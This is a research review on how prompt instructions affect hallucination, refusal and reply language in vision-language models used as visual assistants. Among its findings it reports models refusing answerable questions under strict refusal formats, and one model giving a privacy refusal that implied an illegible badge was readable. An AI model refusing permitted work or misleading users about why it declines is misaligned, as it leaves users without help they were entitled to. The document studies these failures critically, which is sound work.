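Most of the link between length and error comes from differences between the questions. One asked for a description of every visible finding, another whether a particular finding was present, and a third for a list of possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of replies with a hallucination, followed by the average length in characters. It leaves out BiomedCLIP, which matches images to fixed labels rather than writing text.

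| Model | Describe all findings | Is this finding present? | Possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% (1,229) | 20.8% (187) | 97.2% (1,834) |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% (2,084) | 29.8% (339) | 96.5% (2,752) |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% (1,609) | 33.9% (367) | 98.6% (1,399) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% (1,384) | 20.9% (396) | 98.8% (1,897) |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% (1,271) | 65.0% (207) | 98.8% (1,499) |

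Asking for a diagnosis encourages both a long reply and speculation. Length is a weaker sign of a faulty reply when comparing answers to the same type of question. It still separated faulty replies from clean ones fairly well for diagnosis questions, with an AUROC of 78.9%, where 50% is chance. The AUROC was 64.5% for descriptions and 44.9% for yes-or-no questions, the latter slightly worse than chance. The yes-or-no questions are the most similar to the short factual questions that users ask about a packet, and shorter replies to them were no less likely to be faulty.

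The low error rates in the middle column are also less impressive than they look, because the right answer was yes 79% of the time and a model that always said yes would be wrong on only 21% of these questions. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash, which had the lowest error rates, mostly answered yes. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to present and absent findings, LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.0% and Gemini 52.7%, about the same as guessing at random. For these two models, narrow questions mainly hid the hallucination problem, although the researchers recommend them as the easiest first defence against it.

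Simple arithmetic accounts for some of the link between length and error. Suppose each statement in a reply has an independent probability *p* of being unsupported. A reply with *n* statements then contains at least one unsupported statement with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10%, the chance that a reply contains at least one error is 10% for one statement, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Each statement in the longest reply is as reliable as the one in the shortest. A brevity clause reduces the number of statements, so a reply is less likely to contain an error even if the model gets no better at reading the image.

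Errors can also make a reply longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated replies from text models tend to be longer, and that checking length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. It suggests that one reason is a snowball effect, where one mistake leads to more mistakes and more text. If the first mistake comes early, a shorter reply would still contain it.

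### Running out of things to describe

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, investigated whether length itself causes hallucinations. They had three older models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4) describe 500 photographs, and recorded where in each description the invented objects appeared. As in earlier studies, most appeared towards the end.

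In one experiment, they then cropped each photo to its central third. In another, they put two sentences describing the photo in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the models' descriptions, and adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt made them appear even earlier.

The researchers conclude that the risk comes from the pressure to write something complete and coherent. A model first describes what it recognises, then fills the rest of the description with things that would plausibly be there. Cropping the photo or describing part of it in advance leaves less to report, so the model starts inventing sooner. The same invented objects often recurred. When the researchers used five different prompts for the same photo, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one description.

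These experiments measured where inventions occurred, not how many there were, and the models are now old. But the explanation helps clarify what a brevity clause can and can't do. If someone asks for a description of a kitchen, a short answer lets the model stop while it still has real objects to mention. If someone asks about sodium and the photo shows the front of the packet, the model has nothing relevant to report, so even an answer as short as "480 mg" is entirely unsupported. The longer reply "This is the front of a packet of crackers, and no nutrition table is visible" is true.

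### What happens when a prompt changes the length

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave the same models the same text problems and changed only the length instruction. This isolates the instruction's effect, which comparisons of long and short replies do not. From 1,485 problems, Hakim selected the 115 on which small models had beaten large ones and gave them to three small and four large models. The brief prompt limited replies to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

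The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%. The large models' median reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much, and that brevity removes this handicap.

The way Hakim chose the problems probably exaggerates the gain. The large models had got most of these problems wrong, so almost any change of prompt could correct more answers than it could spoil. The reverse was true of the small models. The experiment had no prompt that changed the wording without asking for less text, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 26-point gain came from brevity. Hakim also warns that some of the large models chosen for this test had a strong tendency to over-elaborate, which makes the result an upper bound.

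The brief prompt did not narrow the gap between small and large models on BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question from a supplied passage (the gap was 23.5 points before and 24.3 after). Questions about a photographed document resemble BoolQ more than they resemble mathematics. Accuracy fell for both sizes of model under a third prompt that allowed only the final answer, with no reasoning. Fifty words may still leave enough room to work out an answer. All the problems had answers, so the experiment doesn't show how brevity affects declining.

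Length instructions also affect how easily software can catch an error afterwards. In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) asked three models questions about medical images, using four prompts. Their detection method asks each question many times, with the original image and with distorted copies, and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers differ widely in meaning, the method treats the model's main answer as suspect. The table shows how well one version of the method separated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucinated answers from its correct ones, measured by AUROC.

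| Prompt | Length requested | Radiology questions | Endoscopy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | "as concisely as possible" | 75.6% | 87.9% |
| One sentence | no more than one sentence, and as concise as possible | 72.8% | 85.1% |
| Clinical phrase | a short phrase, not a full sentence | 76.7% | 87.6% |
| Minimal label | "yes", "no" or a short label | 75.0% | 78.3% |

These scores measure how detectable the hallucinations were, not how often they occurred. A prompt could produce fewer hallucinations and still make the remaining ones harder to detect. Even the default prompt asks for concise answers, so there are no long answers for comparison.

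Gautam and colleagues call the one-sentence prompt the hardest for detection, which is true for the radiology questions in the table, but on the endoscopy questions detection was clearly worse with the minimal label. For Med-Gemma, a smaller medical model, the same version of the method scored 53.1% on endoscopy with the minimal label, barely above chance. When a model may reply only "yes", "no" or a short label, repeated answers can't differ much, so agreement between them means less. None of the four prompts gave the model a label for "not visible".

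### Leaving room for a short refusal

Both sets of results may be explained by what the model leaves out when told to be brief. For descriptions and other open-ended requests, brevity helps because a shorter reply contains fewer statements that could be wrong. On an unanswerable question, it can remove the model's objection to the question, unless the prompt explicitly allows a short refusal.

MM-UPD is a good test because the prompt with an added option, such as "None of the above", kept the letter-only instruction, as an appendix by Vardi and colleagues confirms. Replies were as short as before, but one letter now meant that the question had no right answer. Accuracy on unanswerable questions rose by 35 to 67 points for all six models, with InternVL3-8B going from 0.00% to 66.50%, and no model lost as much as two points on answerable questions.

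That is higher than the 44.46% it scored when it could write freely but had no instructions about declining. For this model, being told how to decline mattered more than having space to do so. With both a free reply and an instruction about declining, it reached the 80.15% reported earlier. The letter-only format therefore coincided with a loss of 44 points when the prompt didn't mention declining, and of about 14 when it did. The second comparison is less clean because the letter-only prompt added an option to decline, while the free-reply prompt added an instruction.

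Letting models reply freely did little to make some of them decline. Phi-3.5-Vision declined less than 1% of the unanswerable questions this way, so asking it to be brief could hardly lower that rate. Adding a short option to decline helps only when the model can tell that something is wrong with the question, and none of the six models ever chose that option on the subtler UVQA questions.

If lack of space causes some of the harm, asking for a longer reply should help. Miyai and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-NeXT-13B by adding "Let's think step by step", which does not mention declining. The phrase raised unanswerable accuracy from 39.35% to 68.87% but lowered answerable accuracy from 70.30% to 58.47%. Dual accuracy rose from 27.54% to 44.73%, so the model was not simply refusing everything.

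A strict format that includes a refusal phrase can also make models refuse too often. The text models in Moon's experiment abstained on 91% of questions when the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain", and Ovis2-16B refused a large share of answerable questions when the prompt combined "a single word or phrase" with "I cannot answer". One possible reason is that the refusal phrase always fits the required format, while a correct answer sometimes needs a qualification that the format forbids. For example, a user who asks how much sodium is in a packet might need to know that the figure is per serving. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

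The safest change to the specimen prompt is probably to limit the length of answers but not refusals: 'Answer in a few words. If the photo does not show the answer, reply "cannot be found" and add one sentence on what is missing.' This also avoids the instruction to answer that appears in most of Phare's short prompts.

No published study has tested this suggested wording. A developer could test it by running four prompts on the same set of answerable and unanswerable questions about photos: one with only the length limit, one with only the refusal sentence, one with both and one with neither. If the model declines fewer unanswerable questions with both than with the refusal sentence alone, the length limit is still suppressing refusals. If it declines more answerable questions in that comparison, the limit is making it use the refusal phrase too often, and the developer could first try allowing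 slightly longer answers.

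## Telling the model to use only what the image shows, and questions that push the other way

The image-only clause restricts where a model gets its facts, which a length limit does not do. In the specimen prompt, it reads "Use only what the image shows." Developers often write this clause as a ban, like the LM Studio preset's line against inventing details. They could also write it as a procedure that tells the model to identify what evidence the photo contains and what is missing before it answers or declines. Unlike a ban, which only names the error to avoid, a procedure includes a step that might reveal that the sodium figure isn't in the photo.

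The user's question can also work against the clause when it presupposes something the image doesn't show. For example, a user who has photographed the front of a packet may ask "What sodium figure does the nutrition table give?" without knowing that the table isn't in the photo.

### Bans on guessing

Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) tested a prompt that forbids guessing in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model, and POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a photo contains a given object. The prompt told the model to check that it could see the object, to answer yes only if the object was clearly visible, and not to "guess or infer objects that are not clearly present". They counted the errors the prompt corrected and the new ones it introduced.

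POPE's three sets of questions differ in how tempting the absent objects are.

| Absent objects in the set | Questions | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 2,910 | 88 | 89 | −1 |
| Common objects | 3,000 | 113 | 91 | 22 |
| Objects that often appear with those in the photo | 3,000 | 198 | 92 | 106 |

The prompt introduced about 90 errors in every set, so it helped only where the model had already been making many mistakes. On the hardest set, the share of yes answers that were right rose from 74.7% to 81.6%, but the share of present objects that the model confirmed fell from 89.6% to 83.6%. Only 290 answers changed in that set, and the number of yes answers fell by about 264, so nearly all the changes were from yes to no. Some of the objects the model stopped reporting were in plain view. Raising the threshold for answering yes would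 have the same effect.

Huang and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to what the model computes next. When the prompt included the ban, which tells the model to look carefully at the image, the visual tokens received a smaller share of the attention in 29 of the model's 32 layers. Some of this drop may have occurred simply because a longer prompt has more text tokens to share the attention.

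To separate the effect of the ban from the effect of extra text, the researchers also measured attention under a second prompt, which they call neutral. This prompt tells the model to describe only what is visible and not to infer objects from prior knowledge, which makes it hardly neutral and very close to the image-only clause. It would have been useful to know how it affects accuracy, but they used it only to study attention.

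Adding a much shorter warning, "Be careful.", to every question lowered the F1 score of InstructBLIP, another old model, from 0.887 to 0.874 on the easiest set and left it at 0.818 on the hardest. F1 combines the two shares above. Adding the warning only when the model seemed unsure raised the scores to 0.891 and 0.826.

On POPE, "no" is an ordinary answer, so these results don't show whether a ban makes a model abstain. Hasanov and colleagues tested a ban that did make models decline more often, but it too seemed to make them more cautious in general rather than better at using the image.

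In more recent models, a ban has sometimes had no visible effect. Madhusudhan and colleagues' step-by-step prompt included a ban on unsupported assumptions and made almost no difference. The table compares it with their basic prompt, which had no such ban, for all three models.

| Model | Science questions declined, basic prompt | Science questions declined, steps and ban | Document questions declined, basic prompt | Document questions declined, steps and ban |
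|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

All of these questions were unanswerable, and no rate moved by more than 1.4 points. The prompt also told the models to solve the problem in steps, which may have encouraged them to continue to a solution, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. The ban also didn't say what to write when the inputs were insufficient. Still, the result shows that a developer can't count on such a line to make a model decline.

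### Listing the evidence first

Madhusudhan and colleagues had more success with another prompt mentioned earlier, which had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the present and missing evidence and then decide whether to answer, all in a single reply. The table compares this evidence-first prompt with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with and without the extreme abstain clause.

| Prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Science, answerable accuracy | Science, unanswerable accuracy | Documents, answerable accuracy | Documents, unanswerable accuracy |
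|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 68.0% | 1.6% | 67.8% | 15.7% |
| Step by step, with extreme abstain clause | 60.7% | 47.6% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Evidence first | 64.3% | 62.8% | 46.4% | 82.8% |

Reasoning in writing can't explain the jump from 1.6% to 62.8% on the science problems, because the model also reasoned in writing under the ordinary step-by-step prompt. The paper describes the step-by-step prompt as making models reason about present and missing evidence, but the printed prompt contains no such instruction.

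The evidence-first prompt also named abstention as an option, which the ordinary one didn't, and that alone could account for much of the improvement. The prompt in the middle row combines step-by-step reasoning with explicit permission to decline. Compared with that prompt, the evidence-first prompt increased abstention on the unanswerable science problems by 15 percentage points, and accuracy on the answerable ones was no lower. Looking for gaps in the evidence therefore seems to help with single figures, beyond the effect of permission to decline.

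On documents, the same prompt scored 8.1 points higher than the middle row on unanswerable questions but 17.7 points lower on answerable ones. By the break-even formula used for over-refusal, it would improve overall results only if more than about 69% of the questions were unanswerable.

One possible reason is that a model can nearly always find something missing from a long report, whether or not the question depends on it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiment covered only one model. If it is right, a narrower instruction should do less damage: "Find the part of the photo that gives the answer. If there is none, say so." For the sodium question, this directs the model to the nutrition table rather than to whatever the packet leaves out.

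Listing evidence also makes the answer longer, which conflicts with the brevity clause. The prompts in this study had the model write an explanation before a separately labelled final answer. An app could use the same format and display only the final answer, so the model could examine the photo at length and the user would still get a short reply.

### Users who insist on an answer

A user may press for an answer that the photo doesn't contain, for example by writing "just give me the number". *Tone Matters*, published in January 2026, tested this kind of pressure with Ghost-100, a benchmark of 600 synthetic images. Each image lacks the detail needed to answer its question. For example, the name on a badge is illegible or a clock has no hands, so any name or time in the reply is made up.

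The researchers used five levels of pressure. For a badge, at level 1 they asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. At level 2 they politely asked the model to try to transcribe it, and at level 3 they asked for an accurate transcription. At level 4 they stated that the model was required to provide the name, and at level 5 they demanded it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

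Human annotators judged whether each reply from MiniCPM-V 2.6-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B contained an invention. The rate of invention rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models, but later fell: from level 2 to level 3 for Qwen3-VL, from level 3 to level 4 for Qwen2-VL, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V.

The sharp rise between the first two levels is weak evidence about tone, because only level 1 offers "no" as a complete answer. For the same reason, the rise in severity between those levels, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence about pressure. The sharp rise fits better with the finding that models decline more readily when the prompt gives them a way to do so.

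The researchers suggest that the most aggressive prompts make the model refuse by triggering its safety training. One of their examples supports this. At level 4 a model read the illegible badge as "NATURAL", and at level 5 it declined to disclose the name, citing privacy and security. Under the annotation rules, such a reply is a success because it contains no invented name, but it is a safety refusal and would leave the user believing that the badge was readable. The wider conclusion, that models are better at detecting hostility than rigid demands, goes too far for these prompts, since level 5 is bossy but contains no insults.

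*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) extends Ghost-100 to 800 images, tests nine open models, and gives rates for individual levels. The clearest results are below.

| Model | Replies with inventions, level 1 | Replies with inventions, level 5 | Change in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.62% | 63.75% | highest of the nine models throughout |
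| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.12% | 41.75% | general rise |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.38% | 37.62% | general rise |
| InternVL2.5-8B | about 14% | about 14% | almost none |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 1.50% | 0.12% | peak of 13.50% at level 3 |

Some of the paper's averages are inconsistent with its other figures. It gives Gemma an average of 2.05% over the five levels, but the three rates in the table alone put that average at 3.02% or more. The rates for single levels may also contain errors, so small differences between models mean little.

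The prompts for the 200 new images, which test whether a model reports an absent object, change the decision rule as well as the tone, although Jiang and colleagues say they varied only tone. The level 4 prompt tells the model to lean towards "PRESENT" when uncertain, and the level 5 prompt tells it to answer "PRESENT" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that complies is following a new rule, like one a security screener might use, and isn't simply giving in to a demanding tone. Also, only 717 of the 800 images passed an automatic check, so some may show the detail they were supposed to lack.

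Neither paper describes a prompt that tells the model to decline unanswerable questions, so the results show how models respond to a demanding user without that instruction. They don't show whether models follow the user or the system prompt when the two conflict.

### Questions that assume something false

A question that assumes something false can push a model to invent details. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark designed to separate the effect of a false assumption from failures to recognise what is in a photo. Each photo comes with four questions. For a baseball scene, the first three ask whether the photo contains a bat (it does), a statue (it doesn't) and a baseball cap (it doesn't), and the fourth asks what logo is on the batter's cap.

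The researchers chose the absent cap because caps tend to appear in photos with the other objects in the scene. They measured this for each pair of objects *a* and *b* with pointwise mutual information,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

which is positive when two objects appear together more often than chance would predict. They added up the scores between each absent object and the objects in the photo, then picked the absent object with the highest total.

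| Model | Present object confirmed | Unrelated absent object denied | Plausible absent object denied | False assumption rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

When asked directly, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly said that 85.3% of the plausible absent objects were absent, but it rejected only 58.0% of the questions that assumed they were there. So for at least 27% of the photos, it correctly answered a question like "Is there a cap?" but still accepted a question about the cap's logo. He and Chen found a similar gap between judging whether a question is answerable and answering it.

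Khayatan and colleagues attribute the gap to the false assumption, but the question format also changes, from a yes-or-no question ("Is there a cap?") to a question about the logo that calls for a description. Newer models seem to do better, with Qwen3-VL rejecting 81.6% of the false assumptions.

These rates are hard to compare with the 66.6% refusal rate on MoHoBench's false premises, because a false mention of snowy tundra in a photo of elephants is much easier to catch than a false mention of a cap at a baseball game. A nutrition table is more like the cap, because nearly all food packets have a nutrition table and a question about it sounds reasonable even when the photo shows the wrong side.

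### Attention heads that copy the false number

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry a false assumption into the answer. The researchers tested three models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B, on photos of countable objects. They first asked how many objects there were and kept only the photos that the model counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe the objects but overstated the number by one to five, for example asking it to describe four waterlilies in a photo of three.

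With two to four objects in the photo, the models usually gave the true count but followed the false count in the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they followed it up to 80% or 90% of the time. The size of the error hardly mattered for these larger groups, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a photo of nine. Models were less certain of their own counts for larger groups, which may be why they followed the prompt more often. Across individual photos, however, the correlation between a model's initial probabilities and its tendency to follow the prompt was modest for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), and weak for LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

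To find where this happens, the researchers studied attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between token positions. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often disabling them changed the false count to the true one, then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models.

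| Model | Replies with the false count, before | Replies with the false count, after | Replies with the true count, before | Replies with the true count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered the rate of false counts by only two to six points. When the researchers disabled the heads that copied the false number, accuracy on the plain counting question stayed about the same or improved, so those heads were not needed for counting. Disabling them also greatly reduced the copying of false colours, though the researchers had selected them using only numbers.

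Many of these heads are in the first layer, including the top-ranked one in each model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same language model but different vision encoders, and their two highest-ranked heads are the same. The copying therefore seems to come mainly from the language model, and a better vision encoder alone might not stop it.

This is stronger evidence than He and Chen's hidden-state analysis, because the researchers changed the model's internal processing and observed a different answer. But it covers a narrower problem. The true count was visible in the photo, so the model could report it once the false number no longer interfered. If a photo shows only the front of a packet, it contains no sodium figure, and the model would still have to decline.

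### Setting a grounding instruction against a false assumption

In *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an instruction to check the image can offset a false assumption in the question. They had GPT-4o generate misleading questions about photos and filtered them by hand, leaving 1,000 questions, 778 of them about objects that weren't in the photos. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 correctly said that a photo didn't contain a cat, but named a colour when asked what colour the cat was.

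The researchers then added a long paragraph to the system prompt or, for some models, directly before the question. It told the model to analyse the image, compare it with the objects, numbers, descriptions and setting in the question, and clarify any inconsistency in the reply. This prompt is a procedure, as defined above, and has no fixed refusal phrase. The table shows how often five models avoided being misled.

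| Model | All questions, without paragraph | All questions, with paragraph | False counts, without paragraph | False counts, with paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-vision | 28.1% | 51.5% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 46.5% | 60.6% | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.7% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 45.2% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 18.7% | 82.3% | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4V | 82.8% | 92.2% | 51.6% | 41.4% |

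All five models improved overall, MiniCPM by more than 63 points. But four of them did worse on questions that contained a false count, even though the paragraph told them to check numbers. The average score on those questions fell from 50.3% to 40.3%. There were only 32 such questions, so the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that telling these models to count stopped them from accepting a false number.

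The benchmark contains no ordinary questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Qian and colleagues therefore show that the paragraph offsets many false assumptions, but not whether it worsens answers to ordinary questions. The harm could be substantial. When Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to reject false assumptions, its success on questions with true assumptions fell from 88.0% to 69.6% on another benchmark. A prompt that makes a model more likely to reject a question's assumptions might have a similar effect.

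An abstention clause can also help with questions that make false assumptions, as it did for InternVL3-8B on the RGQA questions, such as the one about pink clothes. That test also included answerable questions, and the clause reduced performance on them slightly for InternVL3-8B but substantially for Ovis2-16B.

All these instructions go beyond "Use only what the image shows", so we can't tell from the results how much that line would achieve alone. The fixed refusal phrase also works poorly when a question wrongly assumes that something is in the photo. If a blind user asks for the sodium figure in the nutrition table and hears "cannot be found", they may conclude that the table is in the photo but has no sodium entry. A developer could add this to the specimen prompt: "If the question mentions something the photo does not show, say that it is not in the photo." The user would then know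 to turn the packet over.

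## Telling the model to answer in the user's language

The specimen prompt includes the instruction "Answer in the language of the question" because vision-language models have often replied in English to people who wrote in another language. A user who can't understand the reply can't follow its advice to turn the packet over. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments for *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. Among the problems the participants rated, language difficulties came second only to misinformation, and one complaint about AI assistants was "Does not speak my language".

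### How a picture made models switch to English

In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) gave four LLaVA-style models 7,740 tasks in 14 languages. Each model did every task twice, once with the image and once with a written description instead. A language-identification program checked whether each reply was in the language of the question, and the researchers labelled 1,000 examples by hand to correct for the program's errors.

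When the prompt included the image, the share of replies in the right language fell by 5.9 to 13.7 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the benchmark. The drop was 10.8 to 19.2 points for the 13B version and 42.9 to 52.9 points for LLaVA-Gemma-2B. For the fourth model, BakLLaVA, the effect on one benchmark was not statistically significant.

To find the cause, the researchers trained variants of LLaVA and tested them in Chinese and German. Using a bilingual language model as the base reduced the problem by 17 points in Chinese and 7 in German. Using a vision encoder trained without text made it worse, as did translating the training examples into the target language. The researchers concluded that the language model caused the problem. They also reduced it without further training by shifting the hidden states in one layer towards the target language, which cut the loss in LLaVA-1.5-7B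 from 8.5 points to 3.0.

Later work suggests that starting from a multilingual language model is not enough to make a model answer in the user's language. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) took a language model trained on 35 European languages and trained it to handle images using only English examples. It then captioned photos in the right language 2.7% of the time for German and 4.4% for Spanish. Adding text-only multilingual data to the training raised these figures to 88.7% and 92.9%. When the researchers left German out of the added text, the German figure was 5.4%.

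The finding about translated training data is also in doubt. *Centurio* (Geigle, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models captioned images in the right language, averaged within groups of languages. For the non-English groups, the averages were at most 6.2% for a model trained only in English, and between 72.9% and 98.2% after training on examples in 100 languages. Hinck and colleagues suggest that poor machine translation may have spoiled their result, but Geigle and colleagues also used machine translation, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

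### Which models reply in the right language

Geigle and colleagues also counted how many captions 15 models wrote in the right language. The table shows seven of these models, with each model's average over all 36 languages tested, including English.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 66.4% | 92.3% |
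| InternVL 2.5 8B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.1% | 54.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 60.2% | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 99.4% | 58.4% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 40.8% |
| Llama-Vision | 52.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 5.9% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 13.2% |

By this measure, several models had nearly solved the problem for widely spoken languages, but others, including the smaller Qwen2-VL, had not. A developer who tests only in Spanish would miss that Phi-3.5-Vision rarely replies in Hindi.

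A model that captions well in a language may not answer questions in it. MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored 92.3% here, but Karamolegkou and colleagues found that it and PaliGemma often answered translated VizWiz questions in English, despite a prompt to use the question's language. Both had trained on VizWiz questions, which were originally in English, and may have learned to answer such questions in English regardless of the prompt.

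Text-only models also switch languages despite instructions. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B was likely to switch to another language. The model's first choice was a token in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among its top three choices 99.29% of the time.

All the models in the table are from 2024, and there seem to be no comparable counts for the strongest models of 2026. Recent multilingual tests mostly measure whether an answer is correct. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), for example, asks models to choose between two images or two captions, and its instructions are in English even when the captions are not. The newest models may follow the language clause almost perfectly, but a developer would have to check that.

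### Accuracy in other languages

For their VizWiz test, Karamolegkou and colleagues machine-translated 500 questions and their reference answers into 34 languages. The table shows accuracy for six of the nine models.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 78.3% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.6% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 44.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 60.2% | 37.8% | 42.9% | 35.6% |
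| LLaVA-v1.6 | 60.1% | 42.0% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 51.0% | 37.4% | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.1% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 16.9% |

These drops overstate how much worse the models understood the photos. The scoring compares each reply with reference answers in the target language, so a correct answer in English usually counts as wrong, which probably explains much of PaliGemma's steep drop. About one in six of the translations that people checked also contained an error. In many of these, the translation software had altered a brand name, such as Dr Pepper, or turned it into ordinary words.

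LLaVA-v1.6 scored 42.0% in Spanish and 43.0% in Māori, which is oddly even for a model that its developers did not design to be multilingual. Frequent refusals could produce this pattern, because more than a quarter of VizWiz questions are unanswerable and a model gets credit for declining those in any language. In one example from the paper, a model correctly read the title of a book, "dog years", when asked in English, but replied that the question could not be answered when asked in Greek. The paper doesn't give abstention rates by language, so it is unclear how common such refusals were.

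The language printed in the photo also affects accuracy. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a test on charts and tables, found that models lose accuracy on non-English images even when the questions and answers are in English. In one example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered an English question correctly from the English and Chinese versions of an image but not from the Arabic one. A Spanish speaker who photographs an imported packet could therefore get a fluent Spanish answer with the wrong sodium figure.

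### Hallucination in Arabic and English

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on hallucination by language. Its dataset pairs each of 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa with one true statement and two plausible false ones. For a photo of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement is that it is a hunting knife. Models judged every statement separately, in English, standard Arabic, and the Egyptian and Levantine dialects.

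The researchers measured how often a model that accepted the true statement also accepted at least one of the false ones:

hallucination rate = (share with the true statement right − share with all three right) / share with the true statement right.

If a model gets the true statement right for 90% of the images and all three statements right for 72%, its rate is 18/90, or 20%. The table gives the results when models replied only "true" or "false".

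| Model | True statements accepted, English | True statements accepted, dialects | Hallucination rate, English | Hallucination rate, standard Arabic | Hallucination rate, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 88% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 93% | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 71% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| AIN | 93% | 97% | 14% | 55% | 79% |

All four models hallucinated more in Arabic than in English. Two of them, AIN and Fanar-Oryx, are Qwen-based models with extra training in Arabic. In dialect, AIN accepted 97% of the true statements but also 62% of the false ones. Fanar-Oryx kept its hallucination rate low but rejected 29% of the true statements, compared with 6% in English. Switching from English to Arabic made AIN more likely to accept false statements and Fanar-Oryx more likely to reject true ones, so a developer can't assume that English test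 results predict even which kind of error will increase.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, ran text-only tests on five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. They also found consistently higher hallucination rates in the languages with less training data, particularly Icelandic.

These experiments change the language of the question, and usually the language of the expected answer too. No published study seems to have tested separately whether an instruction to answer in the user's language changes how often a model declines to answer questions about images.

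### A competition result that seems to support language rules

In *MSA at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning*, Ahmed, Younes and colleagues describe the winning multilingual entry in a competition on exam questions. In their abstract, they credit "concise, language-normalized formats" and a ban on explanations with raising accuracy on English validation questions from 55.9% to 61.7%. But their detailed results show that the stricter prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy only from 55.91% to 57.06%, or four more correct answers out of 347. The rest of the gain came from replacing that model with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

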